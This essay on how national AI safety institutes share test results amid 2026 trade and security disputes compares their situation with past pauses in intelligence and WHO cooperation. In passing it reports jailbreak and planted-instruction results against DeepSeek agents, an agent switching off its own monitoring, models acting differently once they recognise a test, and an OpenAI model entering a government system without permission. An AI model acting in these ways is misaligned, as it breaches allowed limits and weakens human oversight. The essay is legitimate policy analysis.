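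The trade dispute therefore interrupted AI cooperation, but the institutes seem to have kept working together. CAISI publicised the Network's agreed practices in February 2026, two months after the suspension. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which the Network's guidance describes as a joint paper by AISI and CAISI, appeared in April. It explains how to examine the detailed records of a test, for instance to check that an agent really solved a hacking task and that the test worked as intended. The two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 followed in July.

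The April paper is weak evidence, because most of the work on it may predate the dispute. The test of Kimi K3 is better evidence, because the model came out seven months after the suspension. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so the test is weak evidence of whether CAISI became more reluctant to send AISI private results about American models.

The dispute seems to have mainly harmed the agreement that negotiators had linked to trade. That makes sense as a negotiating tactic, because suspending a deal that Britain wanted for investment gave Washington some leverage, while stopping joint work on Chinese models would have deprived the United States of useful information.

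Good relations on defence did not protect the institutes. On 22 September 2026, *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) reported a new partnership between an AI taskforce in the British Ministry of Defence and the Pentagon's AI office. Part of its work will be to protect critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to hold new models back from AISI. An institute that wants to predict whether a partner will keep sharing should therefore look at the officials who control that exchange, because the general state of relations can be misleading.

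### The European Union as partner and regulator

The EU AI Office has the staff and skill to be a valuable partner. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that it was one of only three members that ran the hacking tests in the Network's third exercise. But companies have reason to be wary of a tester that can also sanction them.

For the same reason, a developer might allow AISI to share a result with Canada's institute but not with the AI Office, even if the UK and the EU were on good terms. The office could reduce the problem by separating its testers from its enforcement staff, but a company would have to believe that the separation would last after testers found something alarming.

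The EU's experience with Anthropic's Mythos is consistent with this explanation. AISI tested an early version in April 2026. Anthropic had also given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). The EU got an offer of access only in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and lost it within days when Washington issued its export control directive. Chatham House presumed that the EU would regain access after Washington lifted the directive.

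The delay does not prove that Anthropic feared the EU as a regulator. AISI had worked with the company for longer, and the EU may have wanted conditions that took time to agree. No company has publicly given the office's enforcement powers as its reason for refusing access. The June episode shows that those powers did little to help the office get the model early, and didn't help at all after the American government intervened.

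### Germany's security institute

Germany takes part in the Network only through the EU, but it plans its own institute. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the country's National Security Council made the decision in June 2026, and that a public debate about whether criminals could use Mythos against German banks drew wider attention to the plan. The institute will study the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with international partners on common standards.

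Germans still disagree about the institute's mandate. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to focus on the threats frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty, and to stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in workplaces and public services as well. The narrower mandate would be closer to AISI's work and would probably make it easier for the two institutes to exchange sensitive results. The broader one would give Germany more in common with partners that study how AI affects ordinary users.

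Wählisch also asks when the German institute should have to involve the European AI Office or Germany's own agencies after finding a serious threat. The answer will matter to foreign partners. If AISI sends the institute a confidential result about an American model, and German law requires the institute to report serious risks to the AI Office, AISI would in effect be sharing with a regulator, possibly without the developer's consent. Germany could avoid this by exempting information that foreign partners supply in confidence, but the AI Office might then not learn of a danger that an EU member state knew about.

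An institute that begins in a national security council might handle secrets better than a university centre, and allies might trust it sooner. But Germany is not in the Five Eyes, so it could not simply join the channel that Britain and Canada use.

### Singapore's different kind of work

The Singapore AI Safety Institute focuses more on the products people use than on the underlying models. Its paper *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that people use AI mostly through applications built on models, and that researchers have focused too much on the models themselves. For example, a bank's customer service assistant may leak account details because the bank connected it badly to customer records, even if the underlying model is well protected.

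This work depends much less on early access. Testers can examine an application built on a released model, and the lessons are useful to any country where companies build similar products. Singapore can therefore share most of what it learns with the whole Network, and it has been one of the Network's most active members. It led the language test and half of the agent test, and it maintains Moonshot, the free testing software that it used for both.

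Singapore has less to trade for secret results than AISI does. AISI can offer CAISI its own findings on unreleased models, while Singapore mainly offers methods and findings that it already shares with everyone. But Singapore has skills that the larger institutes lack, especially in Asian languages. *Safer together* mentions that Singaporean organisations worked with Anthropic on attacking its models in different languages and cultural settings. If a model's safeguards were much weaker in Malay than in English, AISI would have good reason to share an early result in exchange for Singapore's help.

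### The talks on "trusted partners"

In June 2026, G7 leaders meeting in Evian, France, discussed a more formal way to divide partners. A few days earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) quotes diplomats who described a scheme that would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Several delegations raised it with Lutnick at the opening dinner.

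One source said that the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approved Japan as a country, Japan's institute might be able to test the models. If it approved only a Japanese bank, the bank could use a model to find flaws in its own software, but the institute might learn nothing. The scheme concerned access to models and would not have required institutes to share their findings with each other.

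In a joint statement, G7 leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess the technology's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Washington lifted the ban two weeks later, which removed the most urgent reason to negotiate exemptions. The governments have not announced a completed scheme.

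Chatham House saw the talks as part of an American preference for bilateral partnerships over wider bodies, and warned that a scheme for certain countries would increase fears of a gap in capabilities and cybersecurity. A list of eligible countries could still be better than the informal system of 2026, because countries could plan their tests if they were included and ask what they had to change if they were not. This would work only if Washington published the criteria and did not revise the list whenever relations with a country worsened.

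The countries included already differ from one group to another. The table compares the Network, the Five Eyes, the G7 and the area to which Britain proposed in October 2026 that some information sharing be limited.

| Partner of Britain | Network | Five Eyes | British proposal | G7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
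| France | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Through the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No | No |

The Network is the only one of these groups that includes South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, so they would lose most if its members stopped sharing. Japan might qualify as a trusted partner for American models, but if the British proposal came to cover AISI's results, it might be unable to receive a British report on the same models.

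## Can institutes share safety information with a rival state?

China belongs to none of those groups, although its companies build most of the frontier models that don't come from the United States. American and Chinese testers could usefully warn each other about accidents and misuse, but each would also be informing a competitor. In the earlier calculation, p was the chance that a partner leaks a result. Here the partner is the rival the institute wants to keep the result from, so p is effectively 1. The institute can safely send only what would do little harm if the rival studied it closely.

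### China's testing bodies

China has no single government institute like AISI or CAISI. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The association mainly represents Chinese experts abroad and advises the government, while its members do the research and testing. They include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT has also published voluntary safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) mention in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

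A foreign institute would have to choose its Chinese counterpart carefully. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own models, so a test method sent there would go straight to a developer. CAICT answers to a ministry that promotes the industry. Tsinghua's researchers can discuss science but can't make commitments for the Chinese government.

China is outside the Network partly because the Network grew out of a statement that ten countries and the EU signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. China had signed the Bletchley Park declaration six months earlier, but it did not sign the Seoul statement, and it had no designated institute when the Network launched that November. Politics is probably the bigger obstacle now. CAISI's mandate includes assessing "adversary AI systems", and NIST says that CAISI takes part in the Network partly to counter authoritarian influence, so the United States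 is unlikely to welcome China as a member.

Chinese testers do work with foreign institutes elsewhere. Staff from CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, AISI, the EU AI Office and the Korean and Japanese institutes contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). No one from CAISI is listed as a contributor. The report is about research priorities, so contributors could take part without sharing any test results.

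### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's main work on China is testing Chinese models for the American government. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The American models did better on most tests, especially in software engineering and hacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their material. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading claims that favour the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American ones.

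American businesses learned about security weaknesses from these results, and the government learned how the competition stood. The results also helped promote American products. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, wanted American companies to win, which is a reason to read the comparison with some care. But DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone who doubts the security results can download the models and repeat the tests.

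CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 are not evidence that it is ready to exchange results with China. It needed no help from China to run them, chose what to test and publish, and disclosed nothing about unreleased American models. In an exchange, CAISI would have to tell Chinese officials something they didn't already know, perhaps including a weakness in an American product, and trust them to do the same.

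Publication gives China some information, because DeepSeek's engineers could read about their model's weaknesses as easily as American customers could, and fix them in the next version. Chinese testers can't examine the best American models in the same way, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep them on their own servers and don't offer them in China. An arrangement that covered only downloadable models would therefore expose far more about Chinese technology than American, and Beijing would have reason to refuse it.

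### Which areas are safest for rivals?

Bucknall and colleagues looked for research that rivals could do together at low risk. One precedent they cite is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

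They considered four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could make the most advanced models more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country that shares.
- It could expose secrets about other technologies, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

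They then applied these risks to four areas in which researchers or governments had already begun or proposed cooperation.

| Area | Main danger | Safer work within it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems | Inspectors may learn about confidential hardware or security | Checking claims that both sides already know about |
| Protocols: shared procedures and standards | Governments may push standards that favour their own companies | Writing down established knowledge |
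| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | A partner may tamper with it or use it to build better models | General testing software, such as Inspect |
| Evaluations: test methods and joint tests | Some techniques improve a rival's models | Tests for false or biased content |

Verification was found to be relatively safe because it confirms a claim instead of uncovering something new. Suppose a Chinese developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset. American inspectors would learn much less from a yes-or-no check of that claim than from investigating everything in the data. The Open Skies Treaty used a similar principle, letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival could still hide a flaw in a verification method to cheat later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying people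 who find flaws.

Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly put existing shared knowledge into an agreed form. For example, institutes can agree on what a developer's safety framework should contain without revealing how any particular developer protects its models.

The ranking is based on reasoning about each area, not on records of leaks from past exchanges. It also covers only the risk of cooperation, and a low-risk project may still be politically impossible. A Chatham House analysis of barriers to AI governance argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If so, the American and Chinese governments might refuse to use the results of verification research that their scientists could safely do together. Joint research might eventually weaken this objection by producing methods that check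 a claim without exposing the model, but methods that rely on secure hardware are still at an early stage.

### One safe item and one unsafe item

Agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident poses little of any of the four risks. Suppose the two countries agreed to report any case in which an AI agent enters a foreign computer system without permission. The definition wouldn't make any model more capable, give either side a technique that the other lacks, or reveal anything about either country's networks. A government could still manipulate the negotiations, for instance by insisting on a definition that excluded its own likely accidents, but the other government could read the draft and object.

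A method for drawing out a model's full hacking ability is a much worse candidate for sharing, because a rival developer could use it too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This began as a simple way to improve answers, and some developers have since built it into their products. A better method for hacking tasks could help China's models catch up, show Chinese officials how Americans test models' hacking ability, and help someone carry out a cyberattack. CAISI might share such a method with AISI, but it would have little reason to give it to CAICT.

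### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials began talking about AI again in 2026, even as their governments competed for partners. At a summit in Beijing in May, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold new talks. In June, the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models. In July, the United Nations held a dialogue on AI in Geneva, and China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, as Asia Times reported. To Brookings, a Washington think tank, these meetings show the United States and China moving further apart (background briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

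The first talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They were the first official US-China talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) had reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the US side.

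Xi visited Washington later that month, and both governments published short summaries of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, planned another session for November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said the two leaders had agreed on the term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, while the Chinese summary used "AI".

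That same week, Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI. Washington was restricting an ally while opening a channel to a rival, but the ally was asking for more. AISI wanted companies to give it unreleased models, whereas Washington had promised China only talks and warnings. Neither government's summary mentions access to models or an exchange of test results.

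Bessent later described a more ambitious agenda. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would bring the dialogue close to the institutes' work. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list this subject.

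No public statement gives CAISI or any Chinese testing body a role in the dialogue or the channel. According to EconoTimes, the two governments have not said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Secretary of State Marco Rubio mentioned conversations "at a technical level" in November but said there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). CAISI staff may have joined those conversations or privately advised the Treasury, but Rubio did not say who took part.

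The choice of officials has caused trouble in US-China talks on AI before. In Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Both sides now coordinate AI issues mainly through their trade negotiators, according to a Fudan University analysis citing Reuters. The delegations should match better, but trade negotiators can't judge whether a test method is safe to share. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

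Fudan University's analysis defends the arrangement on the ground that trade negotiators meet often and have a fairly stable relationship. But the arrangement also ties the AI talks to the trade dispute. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and the two governments still disagree about advanced chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). When Washington suspended its technology deal with Britain over trade, AISI and CAISI kept working together because they had their own relationship, but CAISI and CAICT have no comparable one.

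Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). That account mentions no result from the AI dialogue, and by early December there was no public report that the session planned for November had taken place. The leaders also disagree about wider rules. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation of AI. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for such rules, according to *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026).

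### The case for a narrow exchange

Supporters of exchange argue that some dangers will reach both countries whatever happens in the competition between them. Neither government can recall an open-weight model once criminals have downloaded it, and a new disease would not stop at a border. Bengio and colleagues conclude that sharing much of what safety researchers learn, excluding sensitive intellectual property, often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". Their priorities include shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that a buyer turned away by one supplier can't go to another.

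The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from Chinese and American companies, so it shows that the idea has support on both sides. However, it does not independently confirm the 2025 study, because it cites that study for the claim of mutual interest and Yoshua Bengio helped write both.

The case for sharing with a rival state is strongest for incident alerts. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might take it for an American attack. An institute could promptly tell them when the model got in, which systems it reached and whether the developer had stopped it, without having to explain how it got in.

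Such an alert is an exception to Lara Thurnherr's framework, which reserves reports of cyber incidents for highly trusted partners. Her reasons apply to a full report, which may reveal a method of attack or a weakness that the developer has not fixed, but much less to a short alert. An alert may also be more useful to a rival than to an ally. British officials would probably call Washington before concluding that an American company had attacked them, but Chinese officials might not.

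Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes starting with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would first share limited information about incidents, including some already on the public record. This would let them test the channel before an emergency and find out whether they agree on what is serious, without revealing anything secret.

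### The case against sharing

Opponents of exchange can accept these dangers and still object that safety knowledge is hard to separate from capability. Training a model on people's judgments of its answers, a standard safety technique, makes it less likely to help with harmful requests but also makes it more useful, so a rival that learned to do this better would gain a better product. The same applies to a method that makes an agent follow its instructions more reliably, because armies and companies want reliable agents.

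Critics can also object that an exchange reveals what a country can do. If CAISI asked Chinese testers how to stop an agent from switching off its own monitoring, the testers might reasonably guess that an American model had done so. A detailed incident report could reveal the abilities of an unannounced model. Even a refusal to discuss a subject could be informative if the two sides had discussed it openly before.

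The narrowing gap between the two countries' models makes these objections more pressing for Washington. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 15% early in the year. American officials may therefore want to guard their small lead closely. But as Chinese developers catch up, China has less to learn from American test methods and more to tell the United States about powerful models.

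These objections are persuasive against sharing methods of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, test questions about weapons, results from unreleased models, and anything that describes a country's own defences. They are weak against sharing a common definition of an incident, a standard form for reporting one, general advice on designing tests, or results for models that anyone can download. The argument from shared danger supports sharing all of these harmless items, and also short alerts about accidents that may affect the other country. It does not justify sending the details of an attack when a warning would be enough.

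The hardest cases are problems that both countries urgently need to solve but can't easily discuss without revealing methods. China Daily reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on testing AI systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues also treat this as a priority, because a model that hides its abilities could mislead testers in either country. But a method for drawing out those abilities is among the most sensitive things an institute has. CAISI and a Chinese counterpart could tell each other that they had seen a released model behave differently under testing, and describe the signs, without revealing their methods.

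## What do interruptions in intelligence and health cooperation show?

AI safety institutes have been sharing information for only about three years, and they rarely announce when they withhold something from a partner. Governments have exchanged military intelligence and disease data for much longer. In 2025 several governments cut back these exchanges for political reasons, and press reports show roughly what stopped and what continued.

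### Why states share secrets

Either partner in an exchange of secrets can cheat, as the political scientist James Igoe Walsh explains in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*. The sender can invent intelligence, exaggerate how good its sources are, or hold back facts that might lead the recipient to act against the sender's interests. The recipient can pass the material to a third country, deliberately or through a spy in its offices. Cheating is hard to detect because intelligence services hide how they work even from their partners. The wronged partner also can't easily punish a cheat by damaging its reputation, because a public accusation would reveal what the two had shared.

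States share anyway when they gain enough from it. They gain most when they specialise, for example when one photographs a country's military bases and the other recruits agents in its government. But specialisation also makes a betrayal more harmful, because each partner has stopped doing the work it relies on the other to do. If AISI left all testing for biological risks to CAISI, an interruption would leave Britain without results or staff who could quickly produce them.

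Walsh describes five safeguards. Partners can share intelligence only on topics where their interests are similar, and can specify exactly what they will share. They can monitor each other, agree on penalties, and reform a partner's intelligence service through money and training. The last three usually give the stronger state some control over the weaker one, which Walsh calls hierarchy. He finds it even in the early cold war relationship between the United States and Britain, which historians usually describe as close and equal. The weaker state accepts hierarchy in return for benefits such as aid or protection, but the stronger state has to convince the weaker one that it won't exploit its position.

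On this account, partners need compatible interests more than warm relations. Walsh's examples include China and the United States, which shared intercepted signals about the Soviet Union during the cold war. Webb, who reviewed Walsh's later book on the subject, found this emphasis on interests somewhat reassuring at a time when leaks had made Washington look untrustworthy.

International bodies can also help states share secrets. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that governments often know another country is breaking international rules but keep quiet because disclosure would reveal how they found out. A body that can protect the evidence, analyse it and act on it gives them a way to report the violation. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an article on nuclear weapons by the same scholars, finds that governments shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy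 Agency after it improved its protection of secrets. The usual belief that international bodies work best by being open is therefore incomplete.

The Network has no such agency to receive its members' secret results, and it could not inspect a developer the way the nuclear agency can inspect a suspected site.

### The American pause in Ukraine

In early March 2025, after an angry meeting between Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy in the White House, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine. On 5 March it also restricted intelligence sharing. Krasnolutska, Timu and Drozdiak, in *U.S. freezes some intelligence for Ukraine as pressure mounts*, quote an American official who said the halt covered all intelligence except what Ukraine needed to protect its forces. Outsiders could not tell exactly what was still being shared. The law and policy site Just Security could only hope that Washington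 was still passing on warnings of imminent Russian strikes, which let Ukraine turn on its air defences and send civilians to shelter.

The pause lasted about a week. American officials suggested from the start that it might be short, according to *Trump Administration Also Pauses Flow of Intelligence to Ukraine* (2025). *The US will resume Ukraine military aid and intelligence* (Kakissis, Kelemen and Beardsley, 2025) reported that on 11 March Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire, and the United States said it would resume both aid and intelligence. The director of national intelligence confirmed the next day that the pause was over, according to Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*.

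Washington used Ukraine's dependence on American intelligence to win a concession on another issue, even though Ukraine had not leaked anything. In Walsh's account, the stronger state has to promise to avoid this kind of exploitation. An analysis from Carleton University covers whether similar pauses could happen again.

The United States may have interrupted intelligence sharing with Ukraine in 2026. On 12 October, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine* (2026) relayed a CNN report that Washington had threatened to suspend intelligence unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian energy sites. Livingstone's *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026) reports that two days later Ukrainian officials said some kinds of intelligence appeared to have stopped. Zelenskyy said Kyiv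 got no early warning of ballistic missiles for at least a week. NPR's *Zelenskyy says early warning system for Russian missile attacks resumes* (2026) reports that the warnings returned after he spoke to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others.

Rubio denied any pause and blamed a software problem. The threat makes a deliberate cut plausible. But hours after Zelenskyy first said the alerts were back, Kyiv got no warning of the first of two waves of missiles, as Katola (2026) reports in *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*. The missed warning fits a fault at least as well, since a government that had just decided to restore the warnings had little reason to withhold that one. Although lives were at stake and presidents and ministers were talking by phone, the two sides did not agree in public on whether an interruption had taken place. An AI institute that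 stops hearing from a partner will usually have much less evidence about what happened.

### British and Dutch limits on intelligence for Washington

In the next two cases, the United States was the recipient. Britain has intelligence assets in its Caribbean territories, and for years it helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs. The Coast Guard stopped the boats and detained the crews. In September 2025, the American military began to destroy such boats instead, killing the people on board. British officials believed the strikes were illegal and feared that their intelligence might help select targets, so they stopped sending it, according to anonymous sources quoted by Bertrand (2025) in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*.

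The pause was more than a month old when CNN published that story on 11 November. The British government declined to discuss intelligence matters and called the United States its closest ally on security, according to Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025). It did not deny the report, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*. Because the government never confirmed the pause, it has no reason to announce its end, and outsiders cannot tell how long it lasted. The strikes that prompted it continued, and by late August 2026 they had killed at least 227 people, according to AP's *US military says it killed four in strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat* (2026).

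Canada and Colombia handled the same problem differently. Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence for lethal strikes. Colombia's president publicly ordered his law enforcement intelligence services to suspend all dealings with American security agencies until the strikes stopped.

Walsh's list of betrayals doesn't quite cover the British worry. The Americans were the intended recipients of the intelligence and were not passing it on, but they had begun to use it for a purpose that Britain had not agreed to. Originator control gives little protection against this because it governs who may see information. The same could happen to an AI institute. AISI might tell CAISI how to get past a model's safeguards so that the developer could fix the weakness, and another American agency might use the method to attack a foreign network or cite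 it as grounds for an export control.

The Dutch limits covered more subjects and were less specific. DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) reports that Dutch journalists found in April 2025 that the country's civilian and military intelligence services had not scaled back their work with the Americans, despite worries about privacy and democratic rights. By October the heads of both services said they had become more careful. "That we sometimes don't tell things anymore, that is true," said Peter Reesink, the head of military intelligence. DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025) reports that his civilian counterpart, Erik Akerboom, said they now decided case by case and were alert to the politicisation of intelligence and to human rights violations. Euromaidan Press' *Dutch intelligence chiefs say that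 certain data is no longer shared* also mentions that American officials had accidentally added a journalist to a chat about air strikes. That would be an ordinary security reason for caution, though it isn't clear how much it influenced the Dutch.

Neither director could rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens still reached the United States. Service heads can stop their staff from volunteering a report more easily than they can trace all the data shared through older technical arrangements.

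### The order to stop working with the World Health Organization

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO). The withdrawal required a year's notice, but six days after the order John Nkengasong, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told the agency's staff to stop all contact with the WHO at once, including in technical working groups and online meetings. Tanzania was dealing with an outbreak of Marburg virus at the time, and mpox was spreading in central Africa.

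The ban had exceptions. About a month later, American experts took part by video in the WHO meeting that recommends which flu strains the next vaccines should target. The United States needs that information for its own vaccines, and the WHO relies partly on American laboratories to produce it.

Unlike the pause in Ukraine, this break became permanent in law when the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. It also did damage that restoring contact could not quickly repair. The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, and in May 2025 member states approved a budget for the next two years that was about a fifth smaller than planned, so a partner that returns later may find fewer people to work with.

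### What the interruptions had in common

Governments mostly cut cooperation selectively. Britain stopped sharing one kind of intelligence about one region, and the Dutch services judged each item separately. Washington's pause in sharing intelligence with Ukraine was much wider but had an exception for defence. Washington even relaxed its ban on contact with the WHO where American scientists needed the meeting. Most of this fits Walsh's first protection, which is to limit exchange to subjects where the partners' interests are close. If AI safety institutes behave similarly, in a political dispute they would first stop sharing whatever they fear the recipient will misuse, and would continue general work on test methods.

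Working contacts also tended to survive. British military personnel served on American warships in the Caribbean during the strikes, according to records described in *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes* (Overton, 2026). Odessa Journal reported that the Dutch directors still called relations with the Americans excellent. But friendly contacts don't reliably show what is being withheld. An American liaison officer in The Hague could have had friendly meetings every week in 2025 without learning which reports the Dutch had stopped sending.

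The reason for a cut seems to affect how long it lasts. Washington wanted something from Ukraine in March 2025 and restored the intelligence when it got it. Britain objected to how the Americans were using its information, so it had no reason to resume sharing while the strikes continued. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* argues that helping with the strikes would itself be unlawful, which would mean Britain had no choice. The break with the WHO followed from a decision to leave the organisation altogether, and no technical compromise could have ended it. These are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that an institute that has lost access should find out what the other government wants before assuming the interruption will be short.

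Partners showed some signs of greater caution afterwards. By October 2026 Ukraine was discussing European alternatives to American air defences and the Starlink satellite network, according to Euronews' *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026). But 19 months after the first pause it still depended on the United States for missile warnings, so replacing a partner evidently takes much longer than losing confidence in one. The Dutch had more options, and joined a group of northern European services, including those of Britain, Germany, France and Poland, that now exchange more intelligence and even raw data. Akerboom attributed this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine, so distrust of the United States is at most part of the explanation.

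### How far the comparison holds for AI

Intelligence services own much of what they share. When Trump ended the pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine, American agencies could resume almost at once because the satellites and reports were theirs. AI institutes often hold information that belongs to companies, so two governments could settle their dispute and still have to wait for the developer's consent. Company ownership can also help, because a developer may brief a foreign government directly while the institutes are out of contact. But the developer's own government has to allow this, and the 2026 interruptions in model access show that its permission can't be assumed.

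A missile warning loses its value even faster than a pre-release test result, but once warnings resume, the new ones are as useful as those before the pause. The weeks before a model's launch happen only once, and a pause as short as the one in March 2025 could take up most of them. After the launch, a foreign institute can still run many of the tests itself, whereas Ukraine could not launch its own early-warning satellites.

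The cases are also a skewed sample. All of them involve the United States under one president, so they may reveal more about his administration than about governments in general. They also include only interruptions that became public. Britain's pause stayed out of the press for more than a month, and even two senior Democrats on the congressional committee that oversees American intelligence wrote to the director of national intelligence to ask whether the reports about Britain, Colombia and the Netherlands were accurate (Himes and Castro, 2025). Quieter cuts are probably missing from the record, and so are the many disputes in which officials kept sharing as usual, which don't make the news. An institute can therefore use the cases to see how an interruption may unfold, but not to estimate how likely one is.

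## How often must political conditions be checked?

A decision to share a document can go out of date even if the document doesn't change, because the decision also depends on the recipient, the law and the owner of the material. In October 2025, Britain stopped sending the United States information about suspected drug boats because the Americans had begun to use it differently, though the information was presumably no more sensitive than it had been that summer.

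Suppose AISI had agreed on 10 June 2026 to send the Japanese institute its results on Fable 5 and to answer questions about them for a month. Two days later, a US export control directive almost certainly cut off AISI's access to the model. The results would still have been accurate, but AISI could no longer have rerun a test whose results puzzled the Japanese institute. Anthropic, by then in a dispute with its own government, might also have reconsidered letting the results be shared abroad.

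Decisions to withhold results go out of date too. An institute that withheld a result in late September to avoid annoying Washington had less reason to withhold it after the White House relented in October. Outdated decisions to withhold probably stay in place longer than outdated permissions, because a partner that never heard of a result can't ask for it.

### Thurnherr's conditions in December 2026

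As Thurnherr wrote in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), her framework will need "frequent adaptation" because it rests on conditions that are probably temporary. The first is that the British and American institutes know more than the other members of the Network. They still do, but their positions have diverged. The British AISI now has £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), up from about £50 million in late 2024. It also still tests unreleased models, and on 2 December it published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which draws on such tests.

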